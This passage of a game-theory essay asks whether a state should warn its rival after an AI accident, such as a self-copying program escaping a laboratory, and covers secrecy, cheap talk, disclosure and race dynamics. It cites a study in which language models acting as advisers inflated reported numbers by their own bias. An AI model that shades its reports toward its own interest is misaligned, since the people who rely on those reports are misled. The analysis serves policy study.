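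If B thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival has had an accident, it offers the rival a 0.2 share of what is in dispute. A rival that has had an accident accepts, and no longer gains anything from its secret. A rival that hasn't had one refuses, so war breaks out 40% of the time, although both sides would have been better off with an even split. Whether secrecy risks war therefore depends on how strongly B suspects an accident. This fits *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon which argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

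State A could announce that its forces are in good order, but it would want to say this whether or not it was true. Fearon shows that an announcement with no downside for the state making it generally does not change the other side's demand or the risk of war.

### When strong states can prove their strength

One objection is that a state whose forces are intact should prove it. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, writes that most existing models imply that strong states would reveal their strength if they could, because it would win them larger concessions. Unraveling would then expose the weak states, as it exposed bad safety records.

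Proof of strength is sometimes easy to give. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded the small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and suspected another bluff, so he asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general rode along the lines with him so that he could count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

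In the ultimatum game, an undamaged A gains nothing by proving its condition, because B never offers more than the least A will accept. Suppose instead that once A has proved its condition, the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting. An undamaged A then gets 0.5 with proof and 0.4 if it stays silent, so it proves its condition. B infers that a silent A has had an accident and offers it 0.2. Admitting the accident would bring 0.3, so a damaged A discloses too.

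A state may also find it easier to prove strength than to prove that no accident has happened. It cannot open every laboratory to inspection, but it can hold an exercise to show that the suspect network works. But the exercise would also show B what the network can do.

### When the rival can change its plans

Lindsey's argument is based on the fact that information that improves a state's bargaining position can also lower its chance of winning, because an enemy that knows what the state's army can do will prepare for it. Fearon had noticed this problem in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed a bare claim, and explaining how Japan planned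 to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

In Lindsey's model, one state has two ways to attack. Both sides know how well the first would work, but only the attacker knows about the second. Suppose that A's familiar option is a conventional attack and its secret one relies on a new cyber force, which an accident may have ruined. B can prepare fully for only one of them. A's chance of winning with its best attack might then be:

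| | B prepares for the conventional attack | B prepares for the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| A's cyber force works | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| An accident has ruined it | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A can prove whether it has a working cyber force, and doing so uses no resources. If A does so, B prepares for the right attack, and A would win half the time with a working cyber force and 40% of the time without one. Lindsey assumes that the two sides then settle and split the savings from peace equally, which gives A a payoff of 0.5 or 0.4. But if A keeps quiet, B may prepare for the wrong attack, whether or not A's cyber force works.

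Suppose that war costs each side 0.03 and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's cyber force works. In equilibrium, B makes an offer too low to affect A's choice and, if war comes, prepares for the conventional attack 70% of the time. If A's cyber force works, A gets about 0.56 by hiding it and fighting, compared with 0.5 by proving it, so A always fights. If the force is ruined, A gets 0.4 whether it fights or confesses, and it fights 31% of the time. If A never fought with a ruined force, B would know that any A willing to fight had a working one, and would prepare for it. War therefore breaks out 45% of the time, even though A could have prevented it by showing B whether its cyber force works.

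B could avoid the war by offering 0.47, which is what a damaged A would get by fighting a B that had prepared for the wrong attack. B gains from this offer only if it thinks the chance of a working cyber force is more than about 27%. The damaged A then accepts 0.47 without admitting the damage, which is 0.07 more than it would get by disclosing it.

The result holds only if losses from war are small. At the earlier loss of 0.1, a damaged state would lose more from war than it would gain from surprise. If only undamaged states fought, fighting would reveal that they were undamaged, so both kinds of state reveal their condition, as in the standard reply.

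Lindsey uses two wars to illustrate the two kinds of concealment. In one, the 1991 Gulf War, American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and Iraq's commanders expected several thousand. The Americans had a better option, a sweep through the desert to the west, and could have convinced Iraq that it was feasible by pointing to navigation equipment on sale in shops. Telling Iraq might have brought concessions, but it would have ruined the plan.

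In 1756 France hid a military weakness, much as a state might hide an accident. British leaders believed France could invade England across the Channel, although it had no troop transports in the Channel ports. France kept up the pretence, Britain held its ships and soldiers at home, and the French took the weakly defended island of Minorca. Britain's overestimate of France led it to defend the wrong place rather than become more conciliatory.

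Lindsey chose these cases to illustrate the model, and they do not test it. Both also involve states at war or on the brink of it, when B has to commit its forces one way or the other. In ordinary negotiations, it is much less plausible that A would rather fight a badly prepared B than settle. Even then, as long as B has to spread its defences to cover attacks that A can no longer make, A has a military reason to hide the accident, besides avoiding a worse settlement.

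### States that prefer to look weak

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains why a strong state might imitate a weak one. He starts with China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops were in North Korea. There were more than 300,000, who had marched at night and hidden by day. If China had wanted only to deter the Americans, it should have let them see the army.

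In one model, A makes a demand, and if B rejects it, B decides whether to mobilise more forces before fighting. Suppose mobilising costs B 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute. It reduces a weak A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.25 and a strong A's from 0.7 to 0.5. B then mobilises only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is more than one third.

If B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong A makes a large demand half the time, which reveals its strength, and otherwise makes the same modest demand as a weak A. After a modest demand, B puts the chance that A is strong at one third, so it doesn't mobilise. By making the modest demand, a strong A gives up a better deal, but if B refuses, A fights an unprepared opponent. The more B would lose by failing to mobilise against a strong A, the more A gains from deceiving it, but the less often a strong A pretends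 to be weak, because B mobilises more readily as a precaution.

States in Slantchev's model cannot prove their strength. Lindsey points out that if they could, a strong A would do so and the risk of war would disappear. In Lindsey's own model, however, both strong and weak states stay silent even when proof is free. If a strong state can gain by looking weak, as in Slantchev's model, B has reason to wonder whether an unproven report of a crippled network is a trap, and may not believe a damaged state that confesses.

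In both models A's strength is a secret from the beginning. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no secrets, invest in military capacity and then bargain. They show that, in a large class of models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. If B were certain that A had armed to a particular level, it would make an offer to match, and the two would settle. But A could have gotten the same offer without paying for the arms, so B would be wrong to be certain. As in the inspection game, each side has a reason to be unpredictable.

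This suggests that a state may be secretive before it has any accident to hide. A state that wants B to be unsure of its strength will restrict access to its laboratories and networks from the outset, so B will have trouble telling whether an accident has happened. Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also find that peace returns if states can reveal their capacity perfectly. Their case for secrecy therefore applies best where strength is hard to demonstrate.

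### Does it matter how the two sides bargain?

The numbers so far depend on who makes the offer and what happens after a refusal, but real crises have no fixed procedure. Either side may make proposals, a mediator may step in, and talks can resume after they collapse. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) look for results that hold under any procedure in which each side can reject a settlement and fight.

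A result called the revelation principle lets researchers study simple games instead of trying every possible form of negotiation. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, one can construct a simpler game with the same outcomes, in which each side just reports its private information and does best by reporting honestly. If no such game always avoids war, then no bargaining procedure does.

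Fey and Ramsay's results depend on the kind of secret. An accident might make war more expensive for A without affecting its chance of winning, for example because the army is busy with an evacuation. If A's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the least it will accept falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and B would like to know that. But an even split satisfies A in either case. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the secrets are about cost, some bargaining procedures always keep the peace, and that under all of these a state's payoff does not depend on its secret, so it has no bargaining reason to hide the accident.

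Secrets about strength are harder to deal with, because A's strength also determines what B would get by fighting. When war costs each side 0.1, a fixed share of 0.4 for A keeps the peace even if B later finds out about the accident, since B would get only 0.6 by attacking. If war costs each side 0.05 instead, an undamaged A insists on at least 0.45, and B could get 0.65 by fighting if it knew of the accident. These add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay show that when both sides have secrets of this kind and the cost of war is low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. An outside party could remove the risk by adding to the prize.

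The theorem applies only when the moves available to a state do not depend on its secret. It does not cover cases where an undamaged state can produce evidence that a damaged one could not, so it does not contradict the standard reply about proof.

### Lasting weakness, passing weakness or none

Many accidents have no effect on a state's ability to fight. A pathogen that escapes from a university laboratory may do great harm and still leave A's chance of winning at 0.5. Disclosure then doesn't weaken A's bargaining position, and D includes only the blame and sanctions of the earlier models. But B has to recognise that the accident didn't damage A's forces. If B thinks that more than half of the accidents A reports have damaged A's forces, it will respond to a report by offering 0.2. Because A is as strong as before, it will refuse, and the two may fight.

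When an accident does weaken A, it matters how long the weakness lasts. Fearon models bargaining that continues indefinitely while the balance of power changes. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year and each state values next year at 90% of this one, so the prize is worth 10 in total. War costs each side 1, still a tenth of the total, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A's chance of winning is 0.3 while it is weak and 0.5 otherwise. In Fearon's version, A makes the demands. In the last column, its rival does.

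| What A gets, out of 10 | A makes the demands | B makes the demands |
|---|---|---|
| A is silent and B suspects nothing | 6 | 4 |
| A admits a lasting weakness | 4 | 2 |
| A admits a weakness that will be gone next year | 2, after a war | 3.6 |

State A loses 2 in both columns if it admits a lasting weakness. This is a fifth of the prize, the same share it loses in the ultimatum game. The effect of admitting a temporary weakness depends on which state makes the demands.

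A temporary weakness sounds less serious than a lasting one, but it is more dangerous to admit. If state A admits one, its rival B knows that it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now. With a prize worth 10 in total and a loss of 1 from fighting, B can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from attacking. If B waits, A will recover and demand 0.6 of the prize every year. That leaves B with 3.6 from next year on, plus at most 1 this year if A gives up everything, for a total of 4.6. B therefore attacks. A could prevent this if it could bind itself to demand less after it recovers, but it cannot, and Fearon considers this commitment problem the logic of preventive war.

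If B makes the demands, it can hold A to 0.4 a year even after A has recovered, so it has no reason to hurry. It takes everything this year and leaves A with 3.6, so A loses only 0.4 by admitting its weakness. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to states racing to build an AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. In such a race, an accident that stalled the leading state for a year would give its rival this kind of opening.

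Fearon's model also assumes that the balance of power in the year a war starts decides its outcome. If A's engineers can restore the network in two weeks and B would need two months to prepare an attack, B cannot exploit the weakness, and admitting it should do little harm to A's bargaining position. A could avoid even that harm by reporting the accident after the repair, but the program would then have two more weeks to spread through B's computers.

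## What else does a warning tell the rival?

B's engineers cannot block the escaped program until A describes it. B's planners learn from the same description that A can build software that copies itself, and perhaps that A's best laboratory has had to close. So far the benefit of a warning, h, and the disclosure cost, D, have been separate numbers. In practice both often come from the same message, because B uses it to decide how to protect itself, as A wants, and how to compete, as A fears.

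A has the same problem when its message reaches two audiences, such as a safety agency and a military staff inside B's government, or B's government and A's domestic critics.

### One claim, two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents the simplest model of a message heard by two listeners. The sender knows which of two situations is true and makes a claim that nobody can check. Each listener then chooses between two actions, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each.

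Suppose state A has had an accident that is either serious or minor. State B's safety agency decides whether to disconnect computers, and its military staff decides whether to exploit the accident. Each number is how much better off A is when the agency or the staff believes the truth about the accident's severity than when it believes the opposite.

| Who hears A's claim | Grave accident | Slight accident | Will A tell the truth? |
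|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agency alone | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Military staff alone | −4 | 4 | No |
| Agency and staff together | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Agency and a more dangerous staff (−8, 4) | −2 | 7 | No |

A tells the truth only if neither number in the row is negative. If A spoke only to the staff and the staff believed it, A would call every accident slight, so the staff ignores what A says in private. When the agency is also listening, lying about a grave accident gains A 4 from the staff but loses A 6 because the agency would leave its computers connected. A therefore tells the truth, and the staff learns something that A would never have told it in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If exploitation would reduce A's payoff by 8, the staff's presence instead prevents A from being truthful with the agency, as it would have been in private. They call this subversion.

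Sometimes A will be honest with two listeners together when it would lie to either one separately. Suppose an international relief fund pays only for grave accidents. A always wants the money, so telling the fund the truth gains it 5 when the accident is grave and loses it 3 when it is slight. Telling the original military staff the truth loses A 4 when the accident is grave and gains it 4 when it is slight. Neither listener would believe A in private. In front of both, the truth is worth 5 − 4 = 1 after a grave accident and −3 + 4 = 1 after a slight one, so A is honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

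Domestic critics can instead make a public warning less credible than a private one. If A's government loses 5 when its citizens learn that an accident was grave, an announcement heard by the citizens, the agency and the original staff is worth 6 − 4 − 5 = −3, and A would lie. B would then have reason to believe a confidential message and to dismiss a press conference. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about summit meetings, where publishing every negotiating statement might leave only posturing.

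The private message to B's agency works only if the agency keeps the news from B's military. Few governments would allow that after a grave accident in a rival state, and A could not check whether B's had. A should probably assume that anything it tells either one will reach both.

Even when A would be believed, it may prefer to say nothing. Suppose A has sold control systems to two countries and discovers a dangerous fault in one of the systems. Each country would cancel its contract if it knew its own system was faulty, but would keep paying if it thought the fault was equally likely to be in either. A can keep both contracts by staying silent, but would lose one by honestly saying which system is faulty. In Farrell and Gibbons's version, a boss with two candidates for one promotion keeps both from leaving by not revealing who will get it.

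### How much to say, and to whom

With only two possible situations, A tells everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which suits accidents of varying severity. A wants each listener's response to equal the severity. A listener with a bias of 0.5 wants a response 0.5 above the severity, and one with a bias of −0.5 wants a response 0.5 below it. Losses for A and the listeners grow with the square of the gap between the response they want and the actual response.

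If every severity is equally likely, a listener whose bias is 0.25 or more learns nothing from A in private, because A would understate the severity too much. In public, A behaves as though it faced one listener with the average bias. Suppose a scientific body has no bias and B has a bias of 0.5. In private, A tells the scientific body everything and B nothing. A public statement tells neither of them anything, because their average bias is 0.25.

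If a listener with a bias of −0.5 replaces the scientific body, A's public report can be completely truthful, even though neither B nor that listener would believe A in private. If A understated the severity by 0.1, B's response would be 0.4 from what A wants instead of 0.5, but the other listener's would be 0.6 away instead of 0.5. A's total squared loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.52, so A gains nothing by lying.

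The same calculation applies to a single rival if A thinks the rival is equally likely to overreact or underreact. This uncertainty makes A honest, because A cannot tell which lie would help. In Bond and Zeng's model, uncertainty about the audience instead keeps senders quiet.

A can also combine the two kinds of message. Goltsman and Pavlov work out a case in which one listener has no bias and the other a bias of 0.25:

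1. A announces publicly whether the severity is above or below about 0.73.
2. If it is above, A privately tells the unbiased listener the exact figure.
3. If it is below, A says nothing more to anyone.

A's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 from the best public message and 0.146 from private messages alone. The third step gives A a reason not to say "below" falsely, because saying it leaves the unbiased listener, who wants the same thing as A, poorly informed. If that listener always learned the exact figure, only the biased listener would depend on the announcement, and A would understate the figure.

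In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the sender and the first audience.

In both theoretical models, A can always be honest in public if it would be honest with each listener in private. Goltsman and Pavlov note that this result can fail when a sender can make statements that others can certify. Disclosures backed by proof therefore need separate models.

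### When the proof reaches a competitor

Accounting researchers have studied a company whose evidence reaches both investors and a competitor. In Wagenhofer's 1990 model, as restated in Suijs's *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (1999), the company has a value between 0 and 1 that it can prove or keep to itself. Investors pay what they believe the company is worth. The competitor takes a hostile step, such as entering the market, if it believes the value is at or above a threshold.

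For a state, the value could be the strength of A's AI programme, which any full account of the accident would reveal. Allies and investors support A in proportion to the strength they believe in. B steals designs or cuts off supplies if it thinks the strength is at least 0.5, and this costs A 0.4. If all strengths are equally likely, one equilibrium looks like this:

| Strength of A's programme | What A does | Why |
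|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | Stays silent | Proof would lose it support |
| 0.38 to 0.50 | Discloses | Proof wins support without alarming B |
| 0.50 to 0.78 | Stays silent | Proof would provoke B |
| Above 0.78 | Discloses | The support is worth more than B's hostility costs |

The average strength of an A that stays silent is 0.38, so a silent A gets support worth 0.38 and B leaves it alone. An A with a strength of 0.7 would get only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 by proving its strength. A strong programme can hide only because weak ones are silent too. B cannot tell whether a silent A has a wrecked laboratory or an alarming one, although the two call for very different precautions.

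Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since B and the allies may read silence as the worst news. Suijs shows that any fixed disclosure cost rules out this equilibrium. If proof lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and B's threshold is 0.55, total silence becomes an equilibrium. A gets 0.5 by staying silent, about 0.45 by proving a strength just below 0.55, and at most 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5 even by proving a perfect programme.

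Darrough and Stoughton (1990) studied the same conflict in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, with only two kinds of news, favourable or unfavourable. Suppose A's programme is equally likely to be strong or weak. Support is worth 10 to A if its programme is known to be strong and nothing if it is known to be weak, and hostility from B takes away 8. If B ignores a silent A, silence is worth 5 and proof of strength only 10 − 8 = 2, so A stays silent either way. If B is suspicious enough to act against a silent A, silence is worth 5 − 8 = −3. A strong A then proves its strength and gets 2, and a weak A proves its weakness and gets 0. Here a more suspicious rival learns more, for much the same reason that preemptive sanctions encouraged countries to report outbreaks.

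*Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun 2011) shows how investors affect this result. Its first model leaves them out. The company can face high or low demand and have high or low costs, and a potential competitor is most tempted to enter when both are high. Only that type of company wants to hide, so unraveling exposes it. When the company must borrow, there is a second equilibrium in which a company with low demand and high costs also stays silent, because lenders then charge it less.

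An accident can similarly reveal that a state has a promising technology but handles it carelessly. Such a state has the most to fear from a rival that wants to overtake it. Orhun's result suggests that a careless state with an unpromising technology might also stay silent, to keep its backers.

These results may not carry over to every kind of rivalry. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that firms competing on quantity would disclose nearly everything they knew about demand, while firms competing on price with similar products would seldom disclose their costs. There is no obvious way to tell which of these a contest between two states resembles.

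### Three things a warning can give away

A warning about the escaped program can reveal at least three different secrets, and A can withhold some of them more easily than others.

| What B learns | What B could do with it | Can A leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| That A has such a program | Start or speed up its own | Only by hiding where the danger came from |
| What the program can do | Judge A's progress and copy part of the method | In part, since B needs only the features that help it stop the spread |
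| Which flaws let the program through | Attack A through the same flaws | Until A has repaired them |

A warning reveals that A has information, which can matter even when B learns nothing else. Schaefer (2022) distinguishes leaks that reveal only that a manager has information from leaks that also reveal what it is. In Dye's model, A could hide a bad record because B thought A might know nothing. After a short notice that "something has escaped", B knows that A is investigating, so later silence about the severity looks like bad news. A government that would otherwise send a short notice may therefore withhold it to avoid questions about severity.

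Revealing what the program can do has mixed effects. According to *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a company that discloses an innovation discourages its competitor by revealing its own efficiency, but also helps the competitor, which can use part of the disclosed knowledge. An accident report could likewise convince B that A is far ahead while giving B's engineers some of what they need to catch up.

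Software companies have long experience with the third secret. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and the public later, so that the maker can prepare a repair, called a patch, before attackers learn of the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the models of this practice. In the standard model, by Arora and co-authors, a coordinator sets a deadline for publication and the maker chooses when to release a patch. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to finish the patch but still makes it hurry. The industry settled on a deadline of 90 days.

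This works only if attackers have not already found the flaw, if users patch faster than attackers would find it on their own, and if attackers need time to work out the flaw from the patch. Suppose 20% of users install a patch each week, and attacks do 1 unit of damage a week when nobody has installed it. If attackers need two weeks to study the patch, the total damage is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. If they need only hours, it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3. Landolt and colleagues report that the time attackers need has shrunk from days or weeks to hours.

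A warning that identifies the flaw the program exploited lets B protect its own computers, but also lets it break into A's. A would therefore like to repair its own systems first, which leaves B exposed in the meantime. A could also keep the flaw as a weapon, a choice that other models in the review examine. Suppose the flaw is worth 6 to A as a weapon, but A would lose 20 if B found it independently and used it first. If telling B would lead both to repair it, A should tell B when the chance of independent discovery is above 6/20, or 30%. AI tools that make flaws easier to find raise that chance and so weaken the case for secrecy. A also gains little by repairing its systems quietly if B can discover the flaw by studying the patch.

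Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of a head start to AI models that can find and exploit flaws. In their game, an AI company decides when to release a model to defenders and attackers, who then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. Releasing it to both sides at once can leave defenders no better off, or worse off, while giving defenders early access helps them. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Landolt and colleagues took the abilities in their game from a panel of language models, so its exact figures deserve little weight. They also assume that defender and attacker are different parties, but B can be both.

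A third party could keep the sensitive part of a warning from the rival. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson studied governments that have intelligence about another state's secret nuclear work but do not want to expose how they got it. They argue that an international body can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on the intelligence without circulating it. They found that governments shared more with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, after it became better at protecting secrets. By analogy, A could give such a body a full account of the flaws, and the body could give B only the instructions for blocking the program.

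The fit is imperfect. The governments in Carnegie and Carson's work were informing on others, while A would be informing on itself, so hiding the source would not protect it from blame. B would have to trust instructions it could not fully examine, and A would have to trust that none of the body's staff reported to B. If B received useful instructions from the body, it would still know that somebody had had an accident, and might guess who.

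### News about a race

If A and B are racing to build a powerful technology, B also learns from a warning how close the race is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the effect of such information in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety the winner chose. They concluded that the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

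A two-team example shows why. Capability and safety both run from 0 to 1, every capability is equally likely, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team thinks a win for the other is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Adding 0.01 would make a win 2% more valuable but also 2% less likely (49% instead of 50%), so neither gains by changing. If both capabilities are public, the team that is behind drops all safety, and the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead. The lead averages one third, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

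An accident report can still make this race safer. Suppose B knows that it leads by 0.2, and A then reveals that an accident has set A back by another 0.3. B can now raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.5, which would cut the chance of a disaster from 80% to 50%. If A had been the leader, the same setback would have narrowed the gap, and reporting it could have encouraged B to race harder.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds both effects in a more general model. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. On balance, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. This helps explain the earlier result, since in Armstrong and his co-authors'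 model any lead guarantees victory. How a rival reacts to news of a setback therefore depends partly on whether it believes that coming second by a few months means losing everything.

The effect of a warning also depends on how hostile the rival is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. An accident that halts the leader's programme could let it catch up. A's warning might then make B safer from the escaped program while giving B a reason to release a risky one of its own.

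## Can a warning that cannot be checked be believed?

In most of the examples so far, B acted on A's report because B had proof or took A's word. After a real accident, A often cannot prove how severe it is, so its account is cheap talk. B then has to work out what A gains by giving that account.

### How much a biased government can say

In the earlier case, severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, B matches its precautions to the severity it expects, and A wants them 0.1 lower. The case here is the same, except that A can prove nothing. The 0.1 gap is A's bias, b, and each side loses the square of the distance between the precautions it wants and the ones B takes.

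B can't simply believe the number A gives. If it did, A would report 0.5 after an accident of 0.6. If B added 0.1 to correct for this, A would subtract 0.2 instead. A would respond to each correction by lowering its report further, so exact numbers lose their meaning.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what survives. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. With two intervals, A needs two words, "mild" and "severe", and a cutoff c between them. After "mild", B expects a severity of c/2. After "severe", it expects (1 + c)/2. An accident exactly at the cutoff must leave A indifferent between the words, so the precautions A wants there, c − 0.1, must lie halfway between B's two responses:

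c − 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25, so c = 0.7.

B therefore takes precautions of 0.35 after "mild" and 0.85 after "severe". When the severity is 0.7, A wants precautions of 0.6, which is 0.25 from both levels, so A is indifferent between the two words. When the severity is 0.8, A wants 0.7 and does better by saying "severe". When it is 0.6, A wants 0.5 and does better by saying "mild". A never gains by saying "mild" when the severity is above 0.7 or "severe" when it is below.

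Three messages are not possible when b is 0.1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, repeats the calculation for any number of messages and finds that each interval must be 4b shorter than the milder one before it, a difference of 0.4 here. Three such intervals covering the whole range would have lengths of 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, but a length can't be negative. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three.

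| A's bias, b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closer together as severity rises |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none, so A's words tell B nothing |

B would therefore gain nothing by asking A for a severity score to two decimal places. "Severe" also covers a narrower range of accidents than "mild", because A uses it only when the accident is bad enough to outweigh A's wish to play it down.

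Both governments gain from having the two words. B's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no communication to 0.031, and A's average loss falls by the same amount. But there is always another equilibrium in which B ignores A's messages, so A has no reason to choose them carefully. In his MIT lecture slides, *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives some grounds for expecting the most informative equilibrium, for example if senders dislike lying even slightly and send higher messages when the true value is higher. Rivals who have rarely spoken honestly might still be stuck in the equilibrium where messages are ignored.

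In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender. Under ordinary prompts, most of them announced the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing, which a government would presumably notice.

### Warnings meant to slow the rival down

A may instead want B to be too careful. Suppose the laboratories of both states use the same method to train AI systems, and A tells B that this method caused A's accident. If the method is dangerous, B loses 10 by continuing to use it. B loses 4 by stopping, whether or not the method is dangerous, so it stops only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 40%. Before hearing from A, B puts the chance at 20%.

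Suppose also that A gains 5 whenever B stops, whether or not the danger is real. A would then give the warning every time, and B would learn nothing from it. In a standard example Wolitzky uses, the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, and every equilibrium is uninformative. Whatever A says, B carries on, even when the method really is dangerous. B loses 2 on average, whereas a trustworthy warning would cut the loss to 0.8.

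Talk can be informative again if the precautions A wants from B depend at least partly on the accident's severity. If A wants precautions 0.1 *above* the severity, the earlier calculation reverses and the cutoff moves from 0.7 to 0.3. "Severe" now covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so it gives B less information than "mild", which covers only 0 to 0.3. B should give more weight to whichever statement A would rather not make.

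Even a state that only wants to slow its rival can sometimes tell it something useful. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better. Similarly, suppose A wants B to stop one of two projects and doesn't mind which. The danger of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is B's cost of stopping. If A names the more dangerous project, the chance that B stops one rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B is better off too. This works only while A is indifferent. If A prefers that B stop a particular project, it will name that one, and Wolitzky thinks it unclear whether such equilibria survive small preferences like this.

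### When B does not know which way A leans

So far B has known A's motive. In practice B may wonder whether A is playing an accident down to avoid blame, playing it up to slow B, or telling the truth. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied a similar problem, in which investors can't tell whether a stock analyst shares their interests. Any such doubt makes full revelation impossible, even if the analyst is honest. In some equilibria the analyst reports in broad categories, like the ratings brokerages use. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly pass on bad news but never good news.

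Which statements about accidents B doubts depends on whether it suspects the other government of exaggerating or of minimising. Suppose a grave accident happens in 10 months out of 100. A sincere government warns B only after a grave accident, an exaggerating one warns B every month, and a minimising one never warns B.

| What B suspects | Chance of a grave accident after a warning | After no warning |
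|---|---|---|
| A is certainly sincere | 100% | 0% |
| 20% chance that A minimises | 100% | 2% |
| 20% chance that A exaggerates | 36% | 0% |
| 20% chance of each | 31% | 3% |

A little suspicion of exaggeration does far more harm than the same suspicion of minimising, because most months have no grave accident and an exaggerator sends false alarms in those months. In the first game, B took precautions only if it thought the chance of danger was above one third. With the numbers in the last row, B would ignore a warning even though, in months when an accident has happened, the warning is sincere more often than not.

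Some evidence from markets suggests that receivers discount in this way. *Credibility and cheap talk of securities analysts*, a working paper, models investors who suspect that an analyst may be too optimistic. The model predicts that they will react more to bad news than to good, and that the difference will grow with their suspicion. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions. But investors see many forecasts and can check them against results within months, while a government may receive one accident warning in a decade.

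### Why an adversary's words can still inform

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied tactfully that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private and Germany gave up nothing by sending it, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager (2010) uses the case in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* to challenge the common view among international relations scholars that talk between adversaries carries no information.

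In Trager's explanation, states that decide another state is hostile look for new allies, build arms or strike first. Because a threat can provoke these responses, a government that wouldn't fight has a reason to keep quiet, so a threat is evidence of resolve. In his simulations, this kind of communication makes conflict less likely. Resolved states may also stay silent to catch the other side unprepared, as in Slantchev's model of feigned weakness.

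Trager distinguishes costly signals from cheap talk by where the cost comes from. If sending a message costs the sender $100, the message is a costly signal. If the message is free but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, it is still cheap talk, though the sender has the same reason not to send it falsely.

A confession works in this second way. Suppose A falsely tells B that a program has escaped from A's laboratory. B loses 3 by needlessly disconnecting its computers, and A loses 10 from the sanctions B imposes. Even if A counts half of B's loss as its own gain, the lie leaves A 8.5 worse off. B can therefore believe the confession without evidence. The disclosure cost, D, keeps A from reporting real accidents, but it also makes the reports A does send believable. If B promised never to punish confessions, it would hear more of them but would have to doubt each one a little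 more.

If A can warn B about a shared training method without admitting any fault, A faces no penalty for lying, so B has less reason to trust the warning. A confession is also less convincing when A, like Slantchev's strong state, wants to look weak.

### Talking about two things at once

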